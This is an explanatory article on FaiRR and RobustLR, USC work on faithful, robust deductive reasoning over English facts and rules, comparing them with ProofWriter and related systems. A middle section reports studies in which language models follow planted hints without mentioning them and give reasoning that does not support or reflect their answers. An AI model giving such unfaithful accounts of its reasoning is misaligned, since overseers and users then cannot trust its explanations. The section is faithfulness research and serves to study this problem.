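# Xiang Ren and Soumya Sanyal on faithful and robust deductive reasoning in language models

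## Deduction from facts and rules written in English

Deductive reasoning derives conclusions that cannot be false if the premises are true. Computers have done it for decades with premises in a formal notation, where a program can check every step. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, work from ordinary sentences, and nothing in their design guarantees that their conclusions follow from those sentences. Two papers from the University of Southern California (USC) address this problem. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) introduces a reasoner that computes each conclusion only from the rule and facts it gives as proof. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) introduces a test of whether models still answer correctly after a small change to the logic of a problem.

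Soumya Sanyal, the first author on both papers, was then a doctoral student in USC's INK Lab. Xiang Ren, who leads the lab, was Sanyal's adviser and the senior author. Harman Singh, an undergraduate at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, worked on FaiRR as an intern with the lab, and Zeyi Liao worked on RobustLR while a master's student at USC.

### The task

In both papers, a model receives a theory, meaning a set of facts and if-then rules in English, and a statement that it must judge. The following theory is an invented example. Theories in the research data often have fifteen or twenty sentences.

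- F1: Anne is blue.
- F2: Anne is smart.
- F3: Bob is big.
- R1: Blue, smart people are quiet.
- R2: Quiet people are cold.
- R3: Big people are rough.

The statement "Anne is cold" can be proved from the facts and rules, although no fact states it. F1 and F2 together satisfy R1, which gives "Anne is quiet". That satisfies R2, which gives "Anne is cold". The proof graph records these steps with arrows from F1 and F2 to R1, from R1 to "Anne is quiet", from there to R2, and from R2 to the statement. It doesn't include F3 or R3. The proof applies two rules in sequence, so the statement has a reasoning depth of 2. A statement that only repeats a fact has depth 0. If a statement has several proofs, its depth is that of the shallowest one.

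"Anne is cold" is therefore True. "Bob is not rough" is False because F3 and R3 prove that Bob is rough. "Bob is cold" is Unknown because the theory proves neither that sentence nor its negation. Unknown is also a definite answer, since it is correct only if no combination of facts and rules proves the statement or its negation.

The Unknown label applies only under the open-world assumption, where a sentence that the theory neither proves nor disproves may be true or false. Under the closed-world assumption, any sentence the theory does not prove counts as false, so the only labels are True and False.

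| Statement | Proof | Depth | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is smart | F2 | 0 | True | True |
| Anne is quiet | F1 and F2 with R1 | 1 | True | True |
| Anne is cold | F1 and F2 with R1, then R2 | 2 | True | True |
| Bob is not rough | F3 with R3 proves the opposite | 1 | False | False |
| Bob is cold | none | – | Unknown | False |
| Bob is not cold | none | – | Unknown | True |

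Strictly, only the open-world version is deduction. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, class deduction as monotonic, meaning that new premises can add conclusions but never withdraw one. Closed-world reasoning is not monotonic, since adding the fact "Bob is quiet" to the theory changes "Bob is not cold" from True to False. In the open world, the same fact changes it from Unknown to False, so no proven conclusion is lost. FaiRR and RobustLR both use the three-way answer (True, False or Unknown).

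### From answers to proofs

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, introduced the task along with a model, RuleTaker, that predicts only the answer. Earlier researchers had tried to translate English into formal logic and pass the result to a theorem prover, but few systems could reliably translate more than a sentence or so. RuleTaker skips the translation. Clark and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) already trained on general text. They gave it the theory and the statement as one string and trained it to output a single number, which means True if it is above zero and False otherwise. It got about 99% of answers right on new theories of the same kind. They claimed that the model reproduces the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, but left open whether this counts as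 reasoning.

Training of this sort needs many theories with known answers, so Clark and colleagues had a program generate them. The program draws up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random in logical notation, applies the rules until nothing new follows, and picks some statements that follow and some that do not. It then turns everything into English with templates. Half the questions concern people's attributes ("Alan is blue") and half concern relations, mostly between animals ("The cat chases the dog"). Because the program works out the logic before producing the English, it can record the correct answer and every possible proof.

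The resulting data sets, D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5, each contain about 100,000 questions and are named for the maximum depth of reasoning their questions require. D3, for example, contains questions of depths 0 to 3. There is no D4, but D5 includes questions of depth 4. A researcher can train a model on D3 and test it on D5 to see whether it can handle longer chains of reasoning than those in its training data.

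Templates produce stiff, predictable English, so Clark and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite facts and rules in their own words for a further dataset, ParaRules. One rewrite was "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold." ParaRules has about 40,000 questions on some 2,000 theories, all about people's attributes and none with negation. The best model trained only on templates scored 67% on it, where guessing gives 50%. A model also trained on paraphrased examples scored almost 99%. Models could therefore learn the task in looser English, but most of what they learned from templates did not transfer.

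RuleTaker outputs an answer without a proof. PRover, by Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), adds a proof graph. It keeps RuleTaker's answer module and adds two more, one that predicts whether each fact or rule belongs in the proof and one that predicts whether an arrow connects each pair of them. An optimisation step then assembles a connected graph from these predictions, but the answer module never receives it. All three modules use the same encoding of the whole theory and the statement, and they are trained on the sum of their errors.

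*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020; published at a conference in 2021) replaced these separate decisions with text generated by T5, a transformer that takes text in and writes text out. It also rebuilt the D data sets in closed-world and open-world versions. ProofWriter's "All-At-Once" form writes the answer and the full proof in a single string. Its "Iterative" form starts from the theory alone and writes one conclusion that follows by a single rule, with its one-step proof. The procedure adds that conclusion to the theory and runs the model again, until the model writes "None" to signal that nothing is left to infer. On the theory about Anne and Bob, it might write "Bob is rough", "Anne is quiet", "Anne is cold" and then "None". The procedure then searches the list for the statement or its negation and joins the one-step proofs into a proof graph. Because the Iterative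 form infers everything before using the statement, it can generate conclusions that aren't needed, such as "Bob is rough" here.

### Correct proofs and faithful proofs

Researchers score a proof in these data by comparing it with the reference proofs, and only an exact match counts as correct. A match establishes that the proof is valid, but not that the model reached its answer that way.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no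 explanation.

The same thing can happen with Anne. Suppose a model has learned from its training data to answer True whenever the theory contains two or more facts about the person in the statement. It answers True to "Anne is cold" and, because it has also learned to produce proofs, adds F1, F2, R1 and R2. The answer and proof are both correct, but the model didn't use the proof to reach the answer. This becomes apparent only with a statement such as "Anne is rough", for which True is the wrong answer. A model that takes the whole theory as input can always answer independently of its proof, because when it computes the answer it also has access to the sentences that the proof omits.

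There is evidence that models did something like this. Clark and colleagues took true statements and deleted, one at a time, sentences in the theory that every proof of a given statement needs, so each deletion should have changed the answer. Where RuleTaker had originally answered correctly, its answer changed 81% of the time. In the remaining cases it still answered True even though the theory no longer contained a complete proof, so it must have been relying on something else.

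All-At-Once ProofWriter has a similar gap. When Tafjord and colleagues trained it on proofs up to depth 3 and tested it on open-world questions of depth 5, it got 94% of the answers right but only 35% of the proofs. For more than half of the questions, it gave the right answer with a proof that matched no reference. This is less surprising given that the model writes the answer before the proof. Tafjord and colleagues concede that such proofs are post hoc, and suggest giving each step back to the model as a separate question. This is a useful check on whether the model accepts the step, but it can't show whether the model used the step to reach its answer.

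The ProofWriter paper makes a much stronger claim for the Iterative form, that its proofs are faithful by definition because they consist of steps the model actually took. Sanyal and colleagues disagree, and FaiRR starts from that disagreement. Iterative ProofWriter does take its steps one at a time, but the rule and facts it cites for a step may not be the ones it used. The model has the entire theory as input, and it writes each conclusion before the rule and facts that are supposed to support it.

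They back this up with a small experiment on theories where ProofWriter had made mistakes. Given only the sentences "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", the model concluded that Chris is quiet and gave those two sentences as proof. Then they added "Steve is blue". Now the model concluded that *Dave* is quiet, though no Dave appears in the theory, and gave the same two sentences as proof. The stated proof stayed the same while the conclusion changed, so the added sentence must have influenced the conclusion without being part of the proof. The experiment covers only a handful of cases, picked by hand from known failures, so it is weak evidence of how often ProofWriter's steps are unfaithful, but it is enough to refute the claim that they are faithful by definition.

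FaiRR addresses this by choosing the rule and facts first and withholding everything else from the module that writes the conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg would not consider this design enough to establish faithfulness, because they think a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on reference labels, which rules out proof accuracy as a measure, and that faithfulness comes in degrees. Sanyal and colleagues cite them but describe faithfulness differently, as whether a model has learned the task or depends on shortcuts. A model that answered by a shortcut and reported the shortcut would be perfectly faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense but not in Sanyal and colleagues' sense.

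Newer language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This addresses the objection about order but not the one about access, because the model can still see the whole problem when it produces its answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives an example from the ProofWriter data in which GPT-3.5-Turbo reaches the correct conclusion through steps that do not support it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, collects studies in which researchers inserted a hint about the answer into the question, and models followed the hint without mentioning it in their derivations.

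Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, found the same split at much greater depth. They deliberately spoiled one fact in each of a set of logic programs so that the query no longer had a proof. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but only 34 of its explanations named the fact that was really missing, and 21 blamed facts that the program does prove. (They could see only summaries of the model's reasoning, and used GPT-5.5 itself to sort them, checking a tenth by hand.)

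A reader also can't reliably tell from the text which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from each step of its own solution to a geometry problem and counted how often it reached the same answer. Two sentences in which the model checked its work looked interchangeable, but one made no difference and the other raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

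### Two kinds of robustness

The other word in FaiRR's full title, "robust", covers two properties. One is surface robustness, which means giving the same answer when names or adjectives change and the logic does not. If Anne becomes Paula throughout the theory, or "blue" becomes "soft", every answer in the table above should stay the same. In FaiRR, Sanyal and colleagues test this kind of robustness by swapping in names and attributes that do not occur in the training data. They measure both accuracy and how often the model's output stays the same, because a model that repeated one wrong answer for every variant would be perfectly consistent.

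RobustLR tests logical robustness. It adds "and", "or" or "not" to a rule, or restates the rule in an equivalent form, and the model has to solve the new problem correctly. If R2 becomes "Quiet and tall people are cold", then "Anne is cold" becomes Unknown, since nothing in the theory makes Anne tall, but with "quiet or tall" it stays True. A model that ignored the difference between "and" and "or" could pass every test that changes names and still fail one of these two.

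In ordinary logic, R2 means the same as "People who are not cold are not quiet", so Sanyal and colleagues count a model as wrong if rewording R2 this way changes its answer. But the ProofWriter data follow a narrower convention, in which a sentence is true only if it is a stated fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold. Under that convention, the reworded rule can never yield "Anne is cold", so the correct answer would be Unknown.

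## How FaiRR ties each conclusion to its proof

Each step of a deduction involves choosing a rule, finding facts that satisfy it and working out what follows. Iterative ProofWriter does all three in a single pass of one model. FaiRR uses a separate neural network for each task and runs the networks in that order.

### One cycle at a time

The rule selector is a RoBERTa model. Its input is a single string containing the statement, all the facts and all the rules, with a marker in front of each rule and another at the beginning of the string. The model picks one marker. A marker in front of a rule selects that rule, and the marker at the beginning means "stop".

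The fact selector, a second RoBERTa model, receives the statement, the chosen rule and all the facts, but not the other rules. It decides yes or no on each fact separately, so it can choose two at once for a rule like R1.

The knowledge composer is a T5-large model, the same model that ProofWriter uses in most of the comparisons. It receives the chosen rule and facts, but not the statement, and writes a conclusion. FaiRR then adds this conclusion to the facts and begins the next cycle.

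After the stop signal, a solver searches the conclusions for the statement being tested or its negation, much as ProofWriter's procedure does. The solver is ordinary code that needs no training. It matches strings, adding or removing a "not" to form the negation. If it finds neither sentence, it returns Unknown and no proof. For a True or False answer, the proof graph consists of the rules and facts chosen in each cycle, so no module has to write a proof.

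On the theory about Anne and Bob, a correct run for "Anne is cold" goes as follows.

| Cycle | Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule selector | "Anne is cold"; F1–F3; R1–R3 | R1 |
| 1 | Fact selector | "Anne is cold"; R1; F1–F3 | F1 and F2 |
| 1 | Knowledge composer | R1; F1 and F2 | "Anne is quiet" |
| 2 | Rule selector | "Anne is cold"; F1–F3 and "Anne is quiet"; R1–R3 | R2 |
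| 2 | Fact selector | "Anne is cold"; R2; F1–F3 and "Anne is quiet" | "Anne is quiet" |
| 2 | Knowledge composer | R2; "Anne is quiet" | "Anne is cold" |
| 3 | Rule selector | "Anne is cold"; F1–F3 and both conclusions; R1–R3 | stop |
| – | Solver | "Anne is cold"; both conclusions | True |

The selector has to choose R1 first, because R2 applies only if Anne is quiet, which has not yet been proved. A selector that only matched words with the statement would choose R2, because that is the rule that mentions "cold".

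Suppose the rule selector stops after one cycle. The only conclusion is "Anne is quiet", and the solver finds neither "Anne is cold" nor "Anne is not cold", so FaiRR answers Unknown. This answer is wrong, even though the one step FaiRR took was valid. Stopping too soon accounts for 80% of the FaiRR errors that Sanyal and colleagues sampled. For "Bob is cold", however, stopping immediately and answering Unknown is correct. In both cases the output is Unknown with no proof, so a reader can't tell from it whether the statement was unprovable or the search was too short.

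### Training the modules

ProofWriter would learn the first step above from a single training example, with all six sentences as input and "Anne is quiet", R1, F1 and F2 as output. Sanyal and colleagues turn it into three examples, one for each module, matching the first three rows of the table. Where more than one rule could come next, they choose one at random.

They train each module separately. In their published code, each module has its own commands for preparing data and training, and the modules run together only when FaiRR answers questions. As a result, no module receives a training signal from the final answer. This matters for faithfulness because if the modules were trained together to get answers right, the selectors could learn to pick certain sentences only as signals to the composer. Instead, the selectors learn only to reproduce the choices in reference proofs. The drawback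 is that the composer is trained only on correct selections, so its training doesn't prepare it for a rule and facts that don't fit together.

### What the restriction guarantees

The difference between FaiRR and ProofWriter can be written as two ways of breaking up the probability of a step. Let s be the statement, F the facts so far (including earlier conclusions) and R the rules. Let r be the chosen rule, f the chosen facts and c the conclusion.

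- Iterative ProofWriter: p(c | F, R) × p(r, f | c, F, R)
- FaiRR: p(r | s, F, R) × p(f | s, r, F) × p(c | r, f)

In FaiRR, once r and f are fixed, the rest of the theory can't affect c at all.

For a given rule and facts, FaiRR's composer gets the same input whatever else the theory contains. This rules out the failure in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment on ProofWriter, where adding one fact changed the conclusion from one about Chris to one about Dave.

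Sanyal and colleagues had cut an 18-sentence theory down to the two sentences that the inference needed, and they continued to restore the deleted sentences. With two more restored, the model still concluded that Dave is quiet but now cited "Steve is blue" in support. It made the same mistake on the full theory. The procedure then added "Dave is quiet" to the theory, and from this and a rule that quiet people are cold, the model concluded "Dave is not a cat". In another case, it cited sentence 16 of an 11-sentence theory. FaiRR can't do that either, because its selectors choose from the existing sentences and don't write references.

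The name Dave isn't in the theory, but it is one of the stock names in the training data, so it probably came from the model's weights. Restricting the input doesn't prevent this kind of error, because FaiRR's composer also has weights and could in principle turn "Chris is blue" into "Dave is quiet". But a reader could easily catch the mistake, since they would only need to check two sentences and a conclusion.

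The composer's actual mistakes are milder. From "Oliver is big" and "big people are young" it wrote "the oliver is young", and from two facts about a shoplifter it wrote "the shop is round". Sanyal and colleagues had swapped in both subjects because they don't appear in the training data. When the solver compares strings, even an extra "the" can prevent a match.

The restriction ensures that the composer uses nothing from the theory beyond the chosen sentences, but not that it uses all of them. If the fact selector passed on F1 and left out F2, the composer might still write "Anne is quiet", because in training it had always seen rules like R1 with their conditions met. A proof can therefore list a fact that made no difference to the conclusion.

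The selectors are a bigger limitation. They are ordinary transformers with the statement in their input, and the proof graph shows which rule they chose but not why. A rule selector that had learned the earlier shortcut, answering True whenever the theory contains two facts about the person in the statement, could keep selecting rules when it found two such facts and stop when it didn't. It still couldn't produce a True by itself, because the solver needs a conclusion from the composer that matches the statement, but it could easily produce an Unknown by stopping too soon. So the protection against shortcuts is much stronger for True and False than for Unknown, which requires no chain of steps.

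Sanyal and colleagues argue that a faithful reasoner must first select its premises and then infer from them, because deduction needs premises before it can yield a conclusion. ProofWriter might learn to work that way internally, but nothing forces it to. They call FaiRR causal because it can reach a conclusion only that way, and its answer depends on its conclusions. Their claim is limited to how the proof leads to the answer. It doesn't cover why the model chose that proof, so it doesn't require the selectors to be transparent.

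Sanyal and colleagues also take some of their test results as a sign that ProofWriter's answers don't depend on its proofs. After training on proofs up to depth 3, they compared results at depths 4 and 5. FaiRR's entailment accuracy and proof accuracy both fell by between nine and ten points. Iterative ProofWriter's proof accuracy fell by 11 points but its entailment accuracy by only one. For the All-At-Once form, proof accuracy fell by 22 points and entailment accuracy by less than one. Their interpretation seems right for the All-At-Once form but is less clear for the Iterative form, because its answers also come from a search through its conclusions. A right answer with a non-matching proof could mean that the model cited the wrong sentences, or that it found a valid proof missing from the references.

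### Selection-Inference

Two months after FaiRR, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) at DeepMind proposed much the same division in *Selection-Inference*, using large general-purpose models. Their selection module receives the question and the whole context and picks sentences. Their inference module receives only those sentences and writes what follows from them, which then joins the context. The system does not choose a rule separately. It runs for a fixed number of steps and takes the last inference as its answer, so it does not solve the problem of when to stop.

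The original version involves no training. The same 7-billion-parameter model does both jobs, with a few worked examples of each in the prompt. When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts. So they had it score every sentence in the context and took the one with the highest probability, repeating this until the selection was complete.

This system averaged 59% on ten reasoning tasks. The same model averaged 41% when it wrote its reasoning freely before answering and 3% when it answered directly. The 3% exaggerates the gain over answering directly, because an answer had to match the reference string exactly. When the model only had to rank the possible answers, it scored 57% without writing any reasoning.

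Creswell and colleagues also trained versions of the two modules on ProofWriter data. The inference module passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps, while the selection module reached a little over 80% at most depths after 40,000 steps. Early choices in long proofs were the hardest because they require planning. If FaiRR is similar, its guarantee covers inference, which is the easy part, but not the harder work of choosing what to use, which happens inside the selectors.

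In a sequel, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) call a line of reasoning *connected* if every sentence it uses comes from the context or an earlier step, and *valid* if each step is also logically correct. The structure of their system guarantees connection, but validity depends on the inference module, which they concede may draw a nonsensical conclusion if the selection module passes it two unrelated sentences. FaiRR's structure also guarantees connection but not validity.

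They also tested whether their system's answers depended on its reasoning by removing all the facts from ProofWriter problems and leaving only the rules, which makes a proof impossible. A model that had access to the whole problem while it wrote a proof and then an answer still got 61% right, only four points less than with the facts present. It may have matched the question to a rule with a similar conclusion. The system with separate modules dropped from 78% to 30%, mostly because it now replied that the answer was unknown. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for this sort of test, but Sanyal and colleagues report no equivalent for FaiRR.

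### Measuring faithfulness instead

Current general-purpose models have no such structure tying their answers to the reasoning they write, so researchers have to test how closely the two are connected. The survey *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two common approaches. One alters the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and the other plants a cue in the question to see whether the reasoning mentions it.

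Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, took the first approach with 16 models, deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and counting how often the answer changed. On grade-school mathematics, a deletion changed the answer about 9% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 88% for the older o4-mini. They conclude that most of these models don't use the reasoning they write.

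I think the deletions show less than that. In their own results, Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first, so the reasoning clearly helped. Yet deleting a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. A model that still has the problem and the remaining steps can often infer the missing one, just as a reader could infer "Anne is quiet" from F1, F2 and R1.

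Changing a step is a more demanding test than removing it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, the error led to a wrong final answer in 4% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22% on a general knowledge test and 41% on harder reasoning tasks. The mathematics errors were numerical and the others verbal, but verbal errors in the mathematics problems also rarely led to a wrong answer (6.5%). So the same model may depend on its written steps for hard problems and barely at all for easy ones. Du and colleagues, who did not alter the text, similarly found that fewer solutions to easier mathematics problems contained any step that noticeably changed the likely answer.

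Jia and Mu say that this test measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. A model that overlooks a planted error and still gets the right answer is marked down because it didn't depend on that step, although most users would be pleased with the result. FaiRR would do well on the test but serve users badly, because if someone added a false "Anne is quiet" to its facts and the selectors chose it, the composer would have no information with which to correct it.

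The other approach is to plant a cue, usually a hint such as "I think the answer is B" added to a multiple-choice question. Researchers take the cases where the hint changes the answer and count how often it appears in the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which the hint appeared in the reasoning 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 models with public weights and found rates from 40% to 90%.

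Those numbers depend a good deal on the method used to detect acknowledgements and on which text is checked. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to detect acknowledgements in the same outputs, and the overall rates differed by up to 13 points. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning models write before answering with the answers they give the user. In 55% of the cases where a hint had an effect, the model acknowledged it in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 12% it acknowledged it in neither. The survey cites work suggesting that when a model leaves out a cue, its written reasoning may be incomplete but not false.

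The problem persists in newer models. A Redwood Research project, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them sometimes followed wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that did so most often, and they rarely mentioned it. But the testers could read only summaries of the newest closed models' reasoning, which may have left out mentions that were in the full text. The choice of judge again affected the results, as Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts.

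FaiRR could also fail a hint test. Suppose someone added the sentence "A professor doubts that Anne is cold" to the theory. Both selectors would have it in their input, but the composer would receive it only if the fact selector chose it. If the sentence led the rule selector to stop early, FaiRR would answer Unknown, and its output would not mention the professor.

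## What separating selection from inference gained and cost

FaiRR did slightly worse than Iterative ProofWriter on theories like those in the training data. Sanyal and colleagues trained FaiRR on questions of depths 0 to 3 and compared it with a ProofWriter model that Tafjord and colleagues had trained on the same data. Proof accuracy was 98.8% for FaiRR and 99.7% for ProofWriter. The gap grew with depth, and at depth 3 FaiRR scored 95.3% and ProofWriter 99.1%.

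### Unfamiliar names and adjectives

Sanyal and colleagues made five variants of each theory in D3, replacing every name with a random choice from 18 proper names and 30 common nouns that don't occur in the training data, such as "Paul" and "the shoplifter". They built a second collection by replacing adjectives in the same way, from a list of 30, and a third by replacing both names and adjectives.

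Their consistency measure is the share of variants that leave a model's output unchanged:

C = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(T, s) = f(Tₖ, sₖ)]

Here f is the model's output, T and s are the original theory and statement, Tₖ and sₖ are the kth variant, and N is the number of variants. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ. A model that answers True to the original and to four of the five variants scores 0.8, whether or not True is correct. The table shows the average score over all questions as a percentage.

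| Changed words | Model | Entailment accuracy | Proof accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ProofWriter | 99.8 | 99.7 | – |
| None | FaiRR | 99.2 | 98.8 | – |
| Names | ProofWriter | 89.6 | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Names | FaiRR | 96.8 | 95.9 | 96.4 |
| Adjectives | ProofWriter | 97.8 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Adjectives | FaiRR | 96.7 | 95.6 | 96.5 |
| Both | ProofWriter | 94.8 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| Both | FaiRR | 95.4 | 94.3 | 94.7 |

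FaiRR's clear advantage over ProofWriter is on theories with changed names, and the table probably understates it slightly. The name test has 8,430 theories, exactly six times as many as the D3 test set, so it seems to include the original theories as well as the renamed ones. If so, ProofWriter got only about 88% right on the renamed theories alone.

ProofWriter had trouble with names from the first inference step. It answered 79.1% of depth-1 questions correctly, compared with 96.0% for FaiRR, and 72.7% of depth-3 questions, compared with 89.8% for FaiRR. It still got 98.9% of unprovable statements right, because a garbled conclusion rarely matches the statement, so the answer stays Unknown.

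Sanyal and colleagues infer that ProofWriter relies on spurious patterns involving names, and that FaiRR's restricted inputs leave it fewer such patterns to exploit. But ProofWriter did slightly better than FaiRR when only the adjectives changed, and it scored five points higher when both names and adjectives changed than when only names did. If unfamiliar names were the whole problem, adding unfamiliar adjectives shouldn't have helped.

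One possible explanation is that the shortcut links particular names to particular adjectives. A model trained on many examples of "Dave is quiet" might write "Dave" when concluding that someone is quiet, and an adjective absent from its training data would not prompt this. That would fit the case where ProofWriter generated "Dave is quiet" from a theory that doesn't mention Dave, but Sanyal and colleagues didn't test the explanation. They also ran each experiment only once, so FaiRR's 0.6-point lead with both kinds of change is weak evidence of a real difference.

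They then retrained FaiRR's modules on theories containing the new words. Retraining the knowledge composer alone raised entailment accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5% on the name test and from 96.7% to 98.2% on the adjective test. Retraining either selector alone changed the results by about half a point or less, sometimes for the worse. Retraining all three raised accuracy to 99.1% and 98.7%. So most of FaiRR's remaining accuracy loss on new words came from the composer, which writes the conclusions. The composer receives only the selected sentences, so cues elsewhere in the theory can't have caused its errors. Restricting its input removed one source of error but did not enable it to handle new names, as "the oliver is young" shows.

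Sanyal and colleagues present this kind of targeted repair as something ProofWriter can't offer. ProofWriter has no separate composer to retrain, but retraining the whole model on the new words might have worked just as well. They couldn't check because ProofWriter's training code wasn't public. The training and test theories also drew on the same word lists, so the words were no longer unfamiliar after retraining.

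Replacing words is a mild change. Separating selection from inference gave no visible protection against the looser rewrites that crowdworkers wrote for ParaRules. When neither model had trained on paraphrases, FaiRR did about as badly as ProofWriter, which got 62% of answers right. With ParaRules added to its training data, FaiRR reached 98.7%, close to the 99.1% of an All-At-Once ProofWriter built on a much larger T5.

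### Longer proofs and early stopping

The main drawback appeared on proofs longer than those in training. The next table compares two models trained on questions of depths 0 to 3 and tested on questions from D5.

| Depth | ProofWriter, entailment | FaiRR, entailment | ProofWriter, proof | FaiRR, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| 1 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
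| 2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 96.1 |
| 3 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 95.5 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 88.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 |
| 5 | 96.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 68.1 |

This test was also harder for reasons other than depth. FaiRR had seen depth 3 in training, yet it got 93.4% of these answers right, compared with 96.6% at the same depth in the earlier test. A D5 theory supports about nine conclusions on average and a D3 theory about five, so the rule selector has more options at each cycle.

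Sanyal and colleagues blame FaiRR's rule selector for stopping too soon. In their sample of 50 errors from each model, taken from the ordinary data and the name test, early stopping accounted for 80% of FaiRR's errors and 50% of ProofWriter's. Wrong conclusions accounted for the other 20% of FaiRR's errors and 30% of ProofWriter's. The remaining 20% of ProofWriter's errors were unusable outputs, such as a citation of a sentence that doesn't exist. But ProofWriter made about three times as many errors as FaiRR on the name test, so it may well have stopped early more often there.

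Stopping early always leads to the answer Unknown, so it doesn't lower FaiRR's accuracy on unprovable statements. FaiRR could therefore lose 20 points between depths 1 and 5 and still get 99.4% of the unprovable statements right. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the selector may have learned to treat stopping as the safe choice when it isn't confident about any rule.

At depth 5, FaiRR answered 11% of questions correctly without a proof that matched a reference, and ProofWriter 14%. A model could have found a valid proof that the references omit, but most questions probably have only one. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, worked out which steps every possible proof must contain for 300 of ProofWriter's depth-5 questions. The shortest proof had 5.05 steps on average, of which 4.74 were unavoidable. A question with a second route has at least one avoidable step,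 so at most about three in ten of these questions can have one. Omitted proofs could explain all the unmatched answers only if the models often took second routes and the references usually left them out.

The other explanations reflect less well on the model. If the fact selector picks one fact too many, the match fails even if the step is sound. If it misses a fact, the composer can fill in the missing condition and still reach the right conclusion. Sanyal and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

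### Speed, and the role of the statement

Sanyal and colleagues found that FaiRR was faster than ProofWriter on the development portion of D5, averaging 0.28 hours against 1.01. ProofWriter took the same time at every depth because it always infers everything it can, while FaiRR's time rose from 0.12 hours at depth 0 to 0.46 at depth 4. Nearly every conclusion FaiRR drew was needed for the proof, although at greater depths it missed about 5% of the necessary ones. Juran and colleagues found that 85–90% of the facts in these theories go unused, so there is plenty to skip. When Sanyal and colleagues capped the number of conclusions, FaiRR did better under tight limits, but ProofWriter caught up or overtook it when the limit was ten.

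ProofWriter's conclusions don't depend on the statement being tested, so it could infer everything once and reuse the result for every question about the same theory. FaiRR has to start again for each question, and D5 has about 21 questions per theory. Sanyal and colleagues don't say whether their timings account for this advantage of ProofWriter's.

FaiRR differs from ProofWriter in two main ways. It splits each step among separate modules, and it shows the statement to the selectors. No experiment in the FaiRR paper tests these changes separately, either by hiding the statement from FaiRR's selectors or by showing it to ProofWriter. The effects can therefore only be assigned by argument:

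- The statement probably explains most of the gain in relevance, and so much of the gain in speed, because a selector that doesn't know the question can't tell which conclusions matter. (The composer's shorter input also saves time.)
- It may explain much of the early stopping too. ProofWriter should stop only when nothing new follows, which it can judge from the theory alone. FaiRR's rule selector has to judge whether any further step would help with this particular statement, and that requires looking several steps ahead.
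- The gain on unfamiliar names more likely comes from the split, since the composer never sees the statement. But FaiRR also uses three networks where ProofWriter uses one, and its selectors pick existing sentences and don't write references, so the restriction on the composer's input is not the only candidate.

### Leaving selection to a program

Two years later Ren returned to the same division of labour with a large general-purpose model. Ren's 2024 paper with Wang, Wei and Yejin Choi, *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application*, uses GPT-4 to draw each inference and an ordinary program to select the rules and facts.

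GPT-4 first works through the problem sentence by sentence and stores each fact and rule in both English and the notation of Prolog, a programming language for logic. "All blue, smart people are rough" becomes `rough(A) :- blue(A), smart(A)`. A list of the terms used so far helps GPT-4 avoid giving the same thing two names. The program then tries every rule with every combination of facts and keeps those where the terms match and each variable stands for the same individual throughout. GPT-4 receives each matching rule with its facts, writes the conclusion in both forms and checks whether it answers the question. If not, the conclusion is added to the store and another round begins.

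This selection is closer to ProofWriter's exhaustive search than to FaiRR's selection, because the program searches for anything that follows, without using the question. But unlike FaiRR's composer, GPT-4 has the question in its input when it draws each inference.

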